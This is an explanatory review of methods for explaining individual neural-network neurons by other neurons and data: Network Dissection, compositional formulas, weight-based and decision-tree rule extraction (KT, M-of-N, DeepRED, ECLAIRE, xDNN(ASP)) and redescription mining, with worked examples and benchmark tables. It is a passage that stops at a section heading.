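# Explaining individual neurons by their relations to neurons in other layers and networks

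## What does it mean to explain one neuron by other neurons?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, into an output, such as the name of a scene or a diagnosis. It consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation for that input. The most common such function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the hidden layers, those between input and output, should stand for.

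Researchers have mostly described hidden neurons by the inputs on which they are active, such as those involving dogs or grass. Researchers can also describe a neuron by its relation to other neurons. For example, it might be active when two particular neurons in the layer below are active, or on the same inputs as a neuron in a separately trained network.

Such descriptions start from tables of a network's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is an entity, and a table with its own columns is a view. The neurons of one layer form a view, and so do the neurons of a second network run on the same inputs, or the original data. The idea comes from data mining, where *Redescription Model Mining* (2021) gives the example of regions of the earth, with climate in one view and animals in another. A condition is a statement about one column. For example, *A redescription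 mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) reports the condition "Neuron 9 is between 0 and 0.485" for a network that grades dementia. A rule joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and its support is the set of entities for which it is true. Rules from different views with nearly the same support make up a redescription.

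For image networks, we must also decide what counts as one neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, so one filter produces a whole map of activations. Strictly speaking, each position in the map is a neuron, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat the whole filter as one unit and therefore count pixels rather than images.

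### Concepts, effects and other neurons

*Network Dissection* is the best-known way of describing a neuron by concepts in the input. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. For each filter, they found the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed, kept the image regions above it, and measured how well those regions overlapped with the regions of each concept. The best-matching concept became the filter's label if the overlap was above 0.04 out of 1. Despite this low threshold, human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

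A single word is often too crude a description. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for logical formulas over the same concepts. One filter had the label "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-term formula that included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields reached 0.17, suggesting that the filter responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, formulas of up to ten terms raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still only about a tenth of the combined area of formula and filter. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 filters and judged 69% to be meaningful combinations and the rest to contain at least some unrelated concepts.

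Several later papers address weaknesses in this approach. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaces fixed labels with free phrases, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses models instead of people to mark concepts. Mu and Andreas's search kept only the ten best formulas at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search can miss the best formula, but that trying every formula in their setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

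We can also describe a neuron by its effects on the output. These are easiest to read in the last hidden layer, where one weight connects each neuron to each possible answer. Mu and Andreas examined a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Neuron 99 tends to be active when the two sentences share most of their words. Its weight towards "follows" is 0.043, and its weights towards the other two answers are slightly negative. The network is therefore using a shortcut, because shared words push it towards "follows" whether or not the sentence does follow. In earlier layers, no single weight gives a neuron's effect on an answer, so we have to change the neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of units in a 2020 follow-up.

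The main attraction of describing a neuron by other neurons is that it needs no labelled concepts. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Mu and Andreas's method depends on images with marked regions and is mainly suited to convolutional neurons. A table of activations, by contrast, can be made for any network and any data. Missing labels can also make an explanation inaccurate. Mu and Andreas found a filter that seemed to respond to vertical rails, but Broden has no such concept, so the search returned "cradle or bus or fire escape". A rule over neurons in an earlier layer could in principle pick out the rails without a label for them.

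Explaining a neuron by other neurons could also show how parts combine, since the label "dog" does not specify which earlier activations occur together when the "dog" neuron is active. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, look for these combinations with ExplaiNN, a method that finds rules between sets of neurons in different layers and can chain these rules from the network's output back towards the image.

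The neurons in such a rule have no names, so "Neuron 178 is between 0.98 and 4.5" means nothing to a reader who does not already know what neuron 178 does. One can explain neuron 178 by neurons in the layer before it, and those by still earlier ones, but this only helps if the chain ends in inputs the reader understands. It works for patients' test results, because the input columns have names, but not for photographs, where the chain ends in individual pixels. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, describe a general trade-off: more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less. Rules over neurons stay close to the model but are hard to understand unless someone names the neurons.

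Bau and colleagues found some evidence that single neurons are not arbitrary units, which is a reason to describe them individually. They replaced the 256 filters of one layer with random mixtures of the same filters. The mixing lost no information, and a suitably adjusted network would give the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So in that network, neurons lined up with concepts far better than random directions did. Still, a neuron can't always be understood alone. Fischer and colleagues found five neurons that together corresponded to the flat faces of certain dog breeds, though images made for each neuron alone showed little of this. Other researchers explain features instead of neurons, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that an auxiliary model has learned.

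### Turning an activation into a condition

Rules need statements that are true or false, but activations are numbers, so they have to be converted. The simplest way is to count a neuron as active if its activation is positive. This suits the ReLU, which already sets everything else to zero. Fischer and colleagues use this threshold and concede that it may lose information about activation strength that later layers use. Mu and Andreas also use it. In their sentence network, the strongest examples of some neurons have activations around 30, and the threshold treats these the same as an activation of 0.1.

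A high threshold such as the top 0.5% makes the opposite mistake, because it keeps only the strongest activations and treats the neuron as inactive on all other inputs. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, searched for a formula for each cluster, and found different formulas for different ranges of the same neuron. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the inputs behind lower activations are often quite different from those behind the highest, and that the highest range accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. A rule could therefore match the highest range perfectly and miss nearly all of the neuron's effect.

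Mihelčić and colleagues keep more of the scale by dividing each neuron's range into bins of equal width. They set the width by the Freedman-Diaconis rule, as twice the spread of the middle half of the values divided by the cube root of the number of entities. With 1,000 entities and a spread of 1, each bin is 0.2 wide. They avoid bins with equal numbers of entities because those might group several rare classes together, and they allow sparse bins at the high end to merge. Each bin then becomes a condition. A condition like "between 0 and 0.485" can be true because the neuron is nearly inactive, so a rule may describe when a neuron is off.

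Intervals also have drawbacks. They put nearly equal values on either side of an edge into different conditions, and they ignore differences between values in the same interval. Using more intervals leaves fewer entities in each and creates more conditions to try, so more conditions will match something by chance.

### How good is the match?

Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 100 inputs. The rule "a and b are active", where a and b are two other neurons, is true on 22 of the 100 inputs, including 18 of the 20 on which the first neuron is active.

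| | Rule true | Rule false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Neuron inactive | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the rule's support on which the neuron is active, 18/22 or 0.82. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that the rule covers, 18/20 or 0.90. The Jaccard index combines both kinds of error in one number. It divides the number of inputs on which the rule is true and the neuron is active by the number on which at least one of these holds, which gives 18/(20 + 22 − 18) = 18/24 = 0.75. The papers on images call this "intersection over union", and it is the overlap score in *Network Dissection*. La Rosa and colleagues also report precision and recall, under the names "detection accuracy" and "activation coverage". Plain agreement is less useful because a rule that was never true would agree with the neuron on 80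 of the 100 inputs, compared with 94 for this rule.

Two unrelated sets of these sizes would also overlap somewhat. The rule is true on 22% of all inputs, so by chance it should cover 22% of the neuron's 20, which is 4.4, and the Jaccard index would be around 0.12. The actual overlap of 18 is far higher. Mihelčić and colleagues calculate the probability of such an overlap by treating each input as an independent draw that falls in both sets with probability 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044. A hundred such draws give 18 or more about 4 times in 10 million. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs to test, even without adding a third condition or a "not", and with enough candidates some unrelated rule will pass.

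The Jaccard index has a worse problem with neurons that are active most of the time. If a neuron is active on 90 inputs of 100 and an unrelated rule is true on 90, they overlap by chance on about 81 inputs, which gives an index of 81/99, or 0.82. That is higher than the index in the worked example, even though the neuron and the rule are unrelated. This may partly explain the score of neuron 473 in the sentence network. Its formula is roughly "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'", which must be true of many sentence pairs. Its index is 0.586, far higher than the 0.118 for the word-overlap neuron, yet Mu and Andreas mark its meaning as unclear. La Rosa and colleagues add that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. Reports of a Jaccard index should therefore include the sizes of the two sets and the length of the rule.

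### Coincidence, prediction and production

Someone who explains a neuron as "a and b" may mean only that it co-activates with neurons a and b. For example, on a set of 100 inputs, the neuron was mostly active when a and b were. Co-activation holds in both directions, and it can hold between neurons in two networks that have no connection to each other.

Prediction requires more, because the rule must work on inputs that weren't used to find it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how explanations based on concepts can fail this test. They derived two descriptions of one neuron, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", from the images that most excited it, then had an image generator make new pictures of each. The neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards, so only the coat description worked on new images.

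The strongest claim is that a and b produce the activation. Suppose a toy neuron adds a and b, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, where a and b are each either 0 or 1. It is active when both are 1 and inactive otherwise. Suppose also that a third neuron, d, is active on the same inputs as b but isn't connected to the toy neuron. The rule "a and d" then scores as well as "a and b", and it predicts equally well as long as b and d are active on the same inputs. But setting b to zero turns the toy neuron off, while setting d to zero has no effect on it. If b and d never differ in the recorded activations, telling the two rules apart requires the weights or an intervention.

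Fischer and colleagues write their rules as X → Y, meaning that Y is usually active when X is. They start from the output, so X may be a set of class labels and Y a set of neurons in the layer before, and the arrow then points opposite to the direction in which the network computes. By setting weights to zero, they separately tested whether the classification depended on the neurons they had found.

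### Extracting rules from a whole network

Researchers extracted rules from neural networks long before networks became deep, and two terms from the 1990s are still in use. Decompositional extraction works through the hidden neurons, and *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes its basic aim as finding a rule for each individual hidden and output unit. Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) trace it to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 treated extraction as an ordinary learning task in which the target is the network's own function.

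The pedagogical approach works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It therefore cannot explain a neuron, because two networks with identical outputs but entirely different hidden layers would yield the same rules. The framework of Mihelčić and colleagues can imitate either approach, depending on its input tables. Rules that link two separate networks fit neither term very well.

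The distinction is also unclear for a single neuron. A method can go through a network layer by layer, which makes it decompositional, and still learn each neuron's rule from the recorded activations of the previous layer without using the weights. It then treats each neuron as a small black box and can only predict what that neuron will do.

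## How is a neuron turned into a rule over the layer before it?

There are two ways to turn a neuron into a rule over the layer before it. The methods of the early 1990s described here use the neuron's weights to work out which combinations of incoming activations are enough to make it active. Methods that descend from CRED, a 2001 algorithm, record activations on many examples and learn a rule from the resulting table.

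### Rules from weights

In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) introduced KT (short for Knowledgetron), an early algorithm that uses the weights. KT searches, one neuron at a time, for combinations of incoming activations that make the neuron fire, or become active. Fu tried it on a network that detects wind shear from infrared sensors.

Towell and Shavlik (1993) wrote their own version of this search, which they call fundamentally similar to Fu's, and explained the arithmetic behind it in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They assume that every neuron's activation is near either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). Each incoming connection then contributes either its whole weight or nothing. The neuron fires when the weights of its active connections add up to more than a threshold, which they call the bias.

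Suppose neuron A has a threshold of 3 and receives connections from B, C and D with a weight of 2 each and from E with a weight of −2. No single connection is enough to reach the threshold. B and C together give 4, which is enough unless E is active and lowers the sum to 2. So "B and C and not E" is a rule for A, as are "B and D and not E" and "C and D and not E". B, C and D together give at least 4 even if E is active, so "B and C and D" is also a rule. The search ends with these four rules, after discarding "B and C and D and not E" because a shorter rule already covers it.

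The difficulty is that the number of subsets of incoming connections doubles with each added connection, so a neuron with 20 has over a million. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes KT's complexity as exponential and that of a later algorithm by Tsukimoto as polynomial. Even when Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, they extracted more than 400 rules for a single output neuron, according to Towell and Shavlik.

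Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists of rules often repeat one pattern. The four rules for A together amount to "at least 3 of these 4 are true: B, C, D, not E". This is an M-of-N rule, which makes the neuron active if at least M of N conditions hold. "And" is the special case where M equals N, and "or" is the case where M is 1, so M-of-N rules can express anything ordinary rules can. They can also be far more compact, since a single 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 rules of five conditions each.

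This form suits neurons because a neuron adds up its inputs, and connections with equal weights are interchangeable. Trained weights are rarely exactly equal, so Towell and Shavlik's algorithm first groups weights that are close together and replaces each with its group's average. In their worked example, a neuron with seven incoming connections ends up with three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. With a threshold of 11, one strong connection and all four weak ones fall short at 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, while two strong connections are enough at 12.2. The weak connections never change whether the neuron is active, so the algorithm deletes them, leaving the rule "active if at least 2 of these 3 are active".

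Sometimes two groups of weights matter. In an example from Towell and Shavlik, a neuron fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. It fires if two conditions from the first group are true (10.2), one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). The algorithm writes these as three rules. If a neuron would need more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum instead.

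Averaging and deleting weights can change when a neuron fires, so the algorithm also retrains the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed. The rules therefore describe a simplified copy of the network. The copy was close to the original in Towell and Shavlik's tests on DNA sequences. In recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, the M-of-N rules matched the network's answers on 99% of the training examples, compared with 87% for the rules from the subset search. On a second task, finding the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences, the figures were 93% and 86%.

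The rule sets also differed greatly in size. The subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters. Towell and Shavlik print only nine M-of-N rules for a promoter network, although some contain weighted sums and take effort to read. Agreement was much worse where the network made mistakes, with the M-of-N rules matching it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task. They are therefore a poor guide to the network's errors, which are often what a user most wants explained.

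These rules were readable partly because the hidden neurons had names. Towell and Shavlik built the networks from textbook rules, so one hidden neuron started out as "minus 10", a site about ten positions before the start of the gene, and another as "minus 35". They assumed that training left these meanings largely intact. The top rule could then classify a sequence as a promoter if both sites were present. In a network trained from scratch, the hidden neurons have no such names. If they are ReLU neurons, their activations also have no upper limit, so we can't treat a connection as contributing either its whole weight or nothing.

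### CRED and DeepRED

Decision trees don't need to assume that neurons are either on or off, because they choose their own thresholds. A decision tree sorts examples by tests such as "is neuron 2 above 0.5?". The usual algorithms, C4.5 and its successor C5.0, look for the neuron and threshold that best separate the classes, split the examples there, and repeat this within each branch. Each path from the top of the tree to an end is a rule whose conditions are joined by "and".

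Sato and Tsukimoto used such trees in CRED, which handles networks with one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, explain it with a small example. The first tree predicts the class from the activations of the hidden neurons, and yields the rule "class 1 if neuron 2 is above 0.5 and neuron 1 is at most 0.6". Each of the two conditions then becomes the target of a new tree. For "neuron 2 is above 0.5", we mark every training example as true or false and learn a tree that predicts the mark from the network's input columns. In the example, this gives three rules:

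- input 0 is above 0.5;
- input 0 is at most 0.5 and input 1 is "a";
- input 0 is at most 0.5 and input 1 is "b".

Another tree does the same for "neuron 1 is at most 0.6". Finally, CRED replaces the two conditions with these rules, so the class depends only on input columns.

CRED therefore describes a hidden neuron only at the thresholds that the first tree used, and it gives no rule for a hidden neuron that the tree did not use.

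DeepRED extends this to any number of hidden layers. For each class, it learns a tree over the last hidden layer, turns each threshold in that tree into the target of a tree over the layer below, and continues down to the inputs. It learns only one tree for a condition that appears in several rules. In an example from Zilke and colleagues, a network outputs class 0 if neuron 1 of the second hidden layer is above 0.6 and neuron 4 is above 0.3. Neuron 1 of the second hidden layer is above 0.6 if neurons 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer are both at most 0.4. Neuron 1 of the first hidden layer is at most 0.4 if input 1 is above 0.5 and input 2 is above 0.6.

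At this stage DeepRED has rules that describe each neuron in terms of the layer before it. Zilke and colleagues call the method pedagogical with respect to each neuron's behaviour, because the rules come from recorded activations alone. DeepRED then merges these rules into rules that mention only the network's inputs. Starting at the top, it replaces each condition with the rules for it from the layer below. As it goes, it removes redundant conditions and rules that can never be true, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2.

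Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. They varied the tree size, the amount of training data and the amount of pruning, which here means removing input columns the network can do without. They stopped any run that used more than 10,000 MB of memory or took more than 24 hours.

| Task | Neurons per layer, from input to output | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
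| Handwritten digits, "1" or not | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letters, one against the rest | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| XOR with eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

About 46% of the runs failed, even though these networks are tiny. For the digits, no run finished without pruning. Memory ran out mostly while rules were being merged.

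Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a pedagogical baseline, a single C4.5 tree that predicts the network's answers directly from the inputs. In "Artificial I", the class depends on comparisons between inputs, such as whether input 1 is greater than input 2, which are hard for a tree to express. DeepRED's best rules there had higher fidelity than the baseline's and were much shorter. In "Artificial II", which a tree can express easily, the baseline did much better on both measures. DeepRED's fidelity on "Artificial II" and the letters often fell when it had more training examples.

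DeepRED's clearest success was on XOR, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the eight inputs are 1. With 150 of the 256 possible examples, it found rules that reproduced the network perfectly. The baseline never beat chance on new examples. No single input is informative, so a tree has no useful input to split on.

A smaller case with four inputs shows why the hidden layers help so much. Suppose one hidden neuron computes the XOR of inputs 1 and 2, another computes the XOR of inputs 3 and 4, and the output is the XOR of these two neurons. The four examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of inputs 1 and 2, of inputs 3 and 4, and of the two hidden neurons. They are therefore enough to learn all three steps, whereas a tree that goes straight from inputs to output needs all 16 examples. But Zilke and colleagues built the XOR network by hand, so its hidden neurons were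 sure to compute useful intermediate results, which we can't assume of a trained network.

Even the perfect rules for XOR were not readable. They contained 1,024 conditions, because 128 of the 256 possible inputs have the answer 1 and each needs its own rule of eight conditions. If we keep a hidden neuron for each pairwise XOR, 26 rules of two conditions each are enough. Two are for the output, and each of the six hidden neurons needs four, two for when it is on and two for when it is off. Substitution removed this structure from the final rules, although it had made them easy to find.

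### Growth by substitution

Suppose a rule has two conditions, p and q, and the layer below gives three alternative rules for each, with two conditions per rule. For p and q both to be true, one of the three alternatives for p must hold together with one of the three for q, so the original rule becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules of four conditions. One layer further down, each condition again has three alternatives of two conditions, so each of the nine rules becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules. The total is 9 × 81 = 729 rules of eight conditions.

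| Layers substituted | Rules after substitution | Conditions per rule | Rules if each layer keeps its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 | 43 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 | 259 |

With k alternatives for each condition and c conditions in each rule, substituting through L layers gives k raised to the power c + c² + … + c^L, so the exponent grows exponentially with depth. Actual counts will be lower because some combinations contradict themselves and others are redundant. The numbers in the last column would also be smaller if several rules shared a condition, since the rules for each condition are needed only once. Still, a network with two small hidden layers could use up 10,000 MB. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) concludes that decompositional methods seem impractical for explaining the features of a deep network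 from end to end.

Large rule sets are also unstable. Changing a few training examples can change a decision tree considerably. If two trees each yield four rules instead of three, a rule that combines them becomes 16 rules instead of nine, and the next layer multiplies the difference again. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, give this as the reason rule counts from the same method vary so widely between training samples.

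REM-D is an optimised version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 instead of C4.5 and substitutes rules as soon as it extracts them, whereas DeepRED first extracts the rules for all layers. Substituting early saves memory, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that REM-D produces smaller rule sets with higher fidelity than DeepRED. But REM-D still replaces one condition at a time and has to combine all the alternatives, so its running time remains exponential.

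### How ECLAIRE avoids the growth

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed ECLAIRE, which replaces all the conditions of a rule together. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record its answers and all hidden activations.
2. For each hidden layer separately, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
3. Take each of these rules in turn, say "if p and q, then class 1", and mark every training example according to whether "p and q" as a whole is true.
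4. Learn rules that predict this mark from the input columns, and give each rule that predicts "true" the class of the original rule, here class 1.
5. Pool the rules from all hidden layers and let them vote on the class of a new example.

If the tree in step 4 finds three alternatives for "p and q", the original rule becomes three rules instead of nine. A second rule with four alternatives adds four more, so the counts are added rather than multiplied as in DeepRED. Step 4 also writes the rules directly in terms of the inputs, so only one substitution is needed however deep the layer is. With C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden layers, the size of the widest layer and the cube of the number of examples.

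The drawback of this saving is that, for a deep layer, one tree must describe in a single step what the network computes in several. The tree cannot use the layers in between, whereas DeepRED does.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0. They also included a pedagogical baseline, which uses C5.0 to learn rules that predict the network's answers from its inputs. Their XOR task has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the first two, after rounding. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics tasks, and the letter task has 26 classes. The table gives averages over five splits of the data.

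| Task | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Baseline | 53% | 1 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRED | 88.1% | 9,150 | 391 |
| | REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 | 116 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| MAGIC | Baseline | 85.4% | 58 | 3 |
| | DeepRED | 81.0% | 5,143 | 708 |
| | REM-D | 81.1% | 3,617 | 356 |
| | ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 396 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | Baseline | 94.1% | 151 | 87 |
| | DeepRED | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 |
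| | REM-D | 87.3% | 1,183 | 2,981 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| Letters | Baseline | 60.3% | 468 | 5 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | REM-D | 4.0% | 13,144 | 1,577 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED and REM-D on all four tasks and usually produced far fewer rules. On XOR, its rule count also varied far less between splits than DeepRED's, with a standard deviation of 16 (around a mean of 87) compared with about 16,000. ECLAIRE's XOR rules rarely used inputs other than the two that matter, while many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D relied heavily on the irrelevant ones.

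ECLAIRE's speed advantage is less consistent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that it uses "orders of magnitude less" computing resources, which is true on XOR, but on MiniBooNE it took about as long as REM-D. REM-D finished there only because they had restricted its trees so severely that its fidelity suffered. They also found that using half the training examples roughly halved ECLAIRE's running time and number of rules, and lowered its fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

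ECLAIRE compares less favorably with the baseline. On MAGIC, it gains two percentage points of fidelity but needs nearly seven times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gains half a point with ten times as many rules, and on the letters its fidelity is lower than the baseline's. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few examples satisfy each intermediate rule for a tree to learn from. When they let ECLAIRE treat the input columns as one more layer, its fidelity on the letters rose to 64.7%, above the baseline's. So hidden layers help greatly on XOR, which is known to be hard for trees, but much less on these three more ordinary tasks.

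ECLAIRE also moves away from explaining neurons, since it never learns a rule that links a neuron to the layer before it. It uses hidden activations only to produce intermediate targets, and its final rules refer only to inputs and classes.

### Keeping the rules for hidden neurons

The other solution is to keep the intermediate rules instead of substituting them. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) learns these rules from the top layer down, much as DeepRED does but with C5.0. It writes them as a program in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver works out which statements follow from a set of rules and facts. Given an input as facts, the solver derives which conditions hold in the first hidden layer, then in the next, and finally the class.

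KT and the M-of-N method also produce rules for hidden neurons, and they process every neuron in turn. The program from xDNN(ASP) covers only the neurons and thresholds that appear in a tree for a higher layer, because Trieu and Son kept this restriction from CRED.

They illustrate the method with a network trained on XOR with two inputs. It has four neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second, numbered from 0. The program it produces has six rules, which we can put into words:

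- The answer is 0 if neuron 0 of the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and otherwise it is 1.
- Neuron 0 of the second layer is at most −0.372 if neuron 1 of the first layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- Neuron 1 of the first layer is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

Without the rules for hidden neurons, we would learn only that the network outputs 0 when its inputs are equal. These rules also show one way it could compute that output. In the first hidden layer, neuron 1 has low activation for two zeros, high activation for two ones and intermediate activation when the inputs differ. The neuron above it only has to separate the intermediate values from the low and high ones.

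But the tree could have used any other neuron in the first hidden layer instead of neuron 1. The recorded activations, which Trieu and Son print, contain only four different rows, one for each possible input, and each of the other three neurons also separates equal from unequal inputs perfectly, with a different pair of thresholds. For example, neuron 0's activation is −0.33 or −0.71 when the inputs are equal, and −0.93 or 0.42 when they differ. The second-layer neuron receives connections from all four, so we can't tell from the tree which of them matters most to it. More varied data would rule out some of these alternatives.

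"Otherwise" in the first rule also makes 1 the default answer. The program gives this answer whenever it fails to derive that neuron 0 is at most −0.372, including any cases where the neuron is below the threshold but the rules lower down miss it.

Trieu and Son tested the method on the same kind of ten-input XOR data that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, with networks of one hidden layer. Across five network designs, they report accuracies of 95.1% to 96.3% for the networks and 92.6% to 94% for the extracted programs. In one design, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across the five splits of the data, while xDNN(ASP)'s varied less. On a harder version where three inputs matter, the networks reached 90.3% to 92.3% and the programs 80.7% to 83.4%. An ordinary decision tree was 84.4% accurate on the easier data and 52.3% on the harder.

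Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, not by counting how often the two agree. If the network is right on 96.3% of examples and the program on 94%, they could agree on about 90% to 98%, depending on how many mistakes they share. Both datasets are synthetic, and the tests use only one hidden layer, which is the easiest case for substitution. They therefore don't show how faithful a chain of rules would be to a deep network, where an error in one layer passes to the next.

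Keeping the rules lets researchers study which hidden neurons matter. Trieu and Son score each neuron by multiplying the number of rules that describe it by the number of times it appears as a condition in other rules. In a network with 128 hidden neurons for the harder task, a small group accounted for most of the total score. This led them to try a network with 10 hidden neurons, which reached 92.1%, compared with 91.9% for the larger one. The result supports the score less than it seems to, because a design with 16 neurons had already reached 90.8%, so the task doesn't need many neurons. A better test would be to remove the low-scoring neurons from the original network and see whether its answers change.

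Trieu and Son state that the program grows only in proportion to the network's size, but concede that it may still be hard to inspect by eye. Each rule is short, but in a network with many layers, tracing a neuron back to the inputs may involve hundreds of them.

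## How does redescription mining relate a neuron to other layers and to the data?

The methods in the previous section explain a neuron by working down through its own network. Redescription mining needs only two or more tables about the same entities, so it can compare a neuron deep in a network with patients' test results without using the layers in between. It also treats the tables alike, so it can change the rules on both sides until they match, whereas DeepRED fixes a threshold for a neuron and then looks for rules that predict it.

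### Two descriptions of the same entities

Kumar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced redescription mining in *Turning CARTwheels* in the early 2000s. They had genes in mind, which biologists describe in many different ways, but they explain the idea with countries. In their data, the US, the UK, Japan, France and Germany have defence budgets above $30 billion, and the US, the UK, Russia, France and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council. Three countries are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43. Having nuclear weapons matches permanent membership better. Kumar and colleagues list eight countries with nuclear arsenals, including all five permanent members, so the index is 5/8, or 0.63.

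They then change both descriptions. "Defence budget above $30 billion and a nuclear arsenal" and "permanent member without a history of communism" are both true of the US, the UK and France. The index is now 1, but the match involves only three countries and required two extra conditions.

Formally, suppose there are N entities and n views. A redescription consists of n rules, one from each view. If S₁ is the support of the first rule, S₂ that of the second and so on, the support of the redescription is the set of entities for which all n rules are true. The Jaccard index is

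J = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of entities in a set. Adding a view can lower this index but never raise it. Suppose three rules are each true of 100 entities, all three share 80 of these, and no two share any others. Any two of the rules have an index of 80/120, or 0.67, but the three together have 80/140, or 0.57. We therefore can't compare indices directly if they come from different numbers of views.

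The p-value is the probability that unrelated rules would overlap at least this much. If the rules are unrelated, the probability π that all of them are true of a given entity is the product of their separate shares, (|S₁|/N) × … × (|Sₙ|/N). If they are in fact all true of s entities, then

p = Σ C(N, k) πᵏ (1 − π)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = s to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k entities out of N. For two rules, this is the calculation from the example with 100 inputs earlier.

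A low p-value doesn't mean the match is good, and broad rules can have a high index by chance, as Kumar and colleagues warned. Mihelčić and colleagues therefore discard redescriptions whose support is more than 80% of the entities or fewer than ten entities. The upper limit helps only a little. Two unrelated rules that are each true of 80% of the entities overlap on 64% by chance, which gives an index of 0.67. With 10,000 entities, an overlap of 65.2% is enough for a p-value below 0.01. Such a pair would pass both the support limit and the p-value test, even though the rules are almost unrelated.

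There are too many pairs of rules to try them all, so Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, CARTwheels, uses decision trees. It grows a tree over one table, which sorts the entities into groups, and then a tree over the other table that predicts each entity's group. If a path in one tree leads to nearly the same entities as a path in the other, the two paths form a redescription. The algorithm then replaces the older tree with a new one grown to match the newer tree, and repeats. Regrowing the trees can also simplify the rules. In a toy example with five objects, one group at first needs a formula with three descriptors, but only one descriptor after the tree is regrown.

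### Explaining a land-cover classifier

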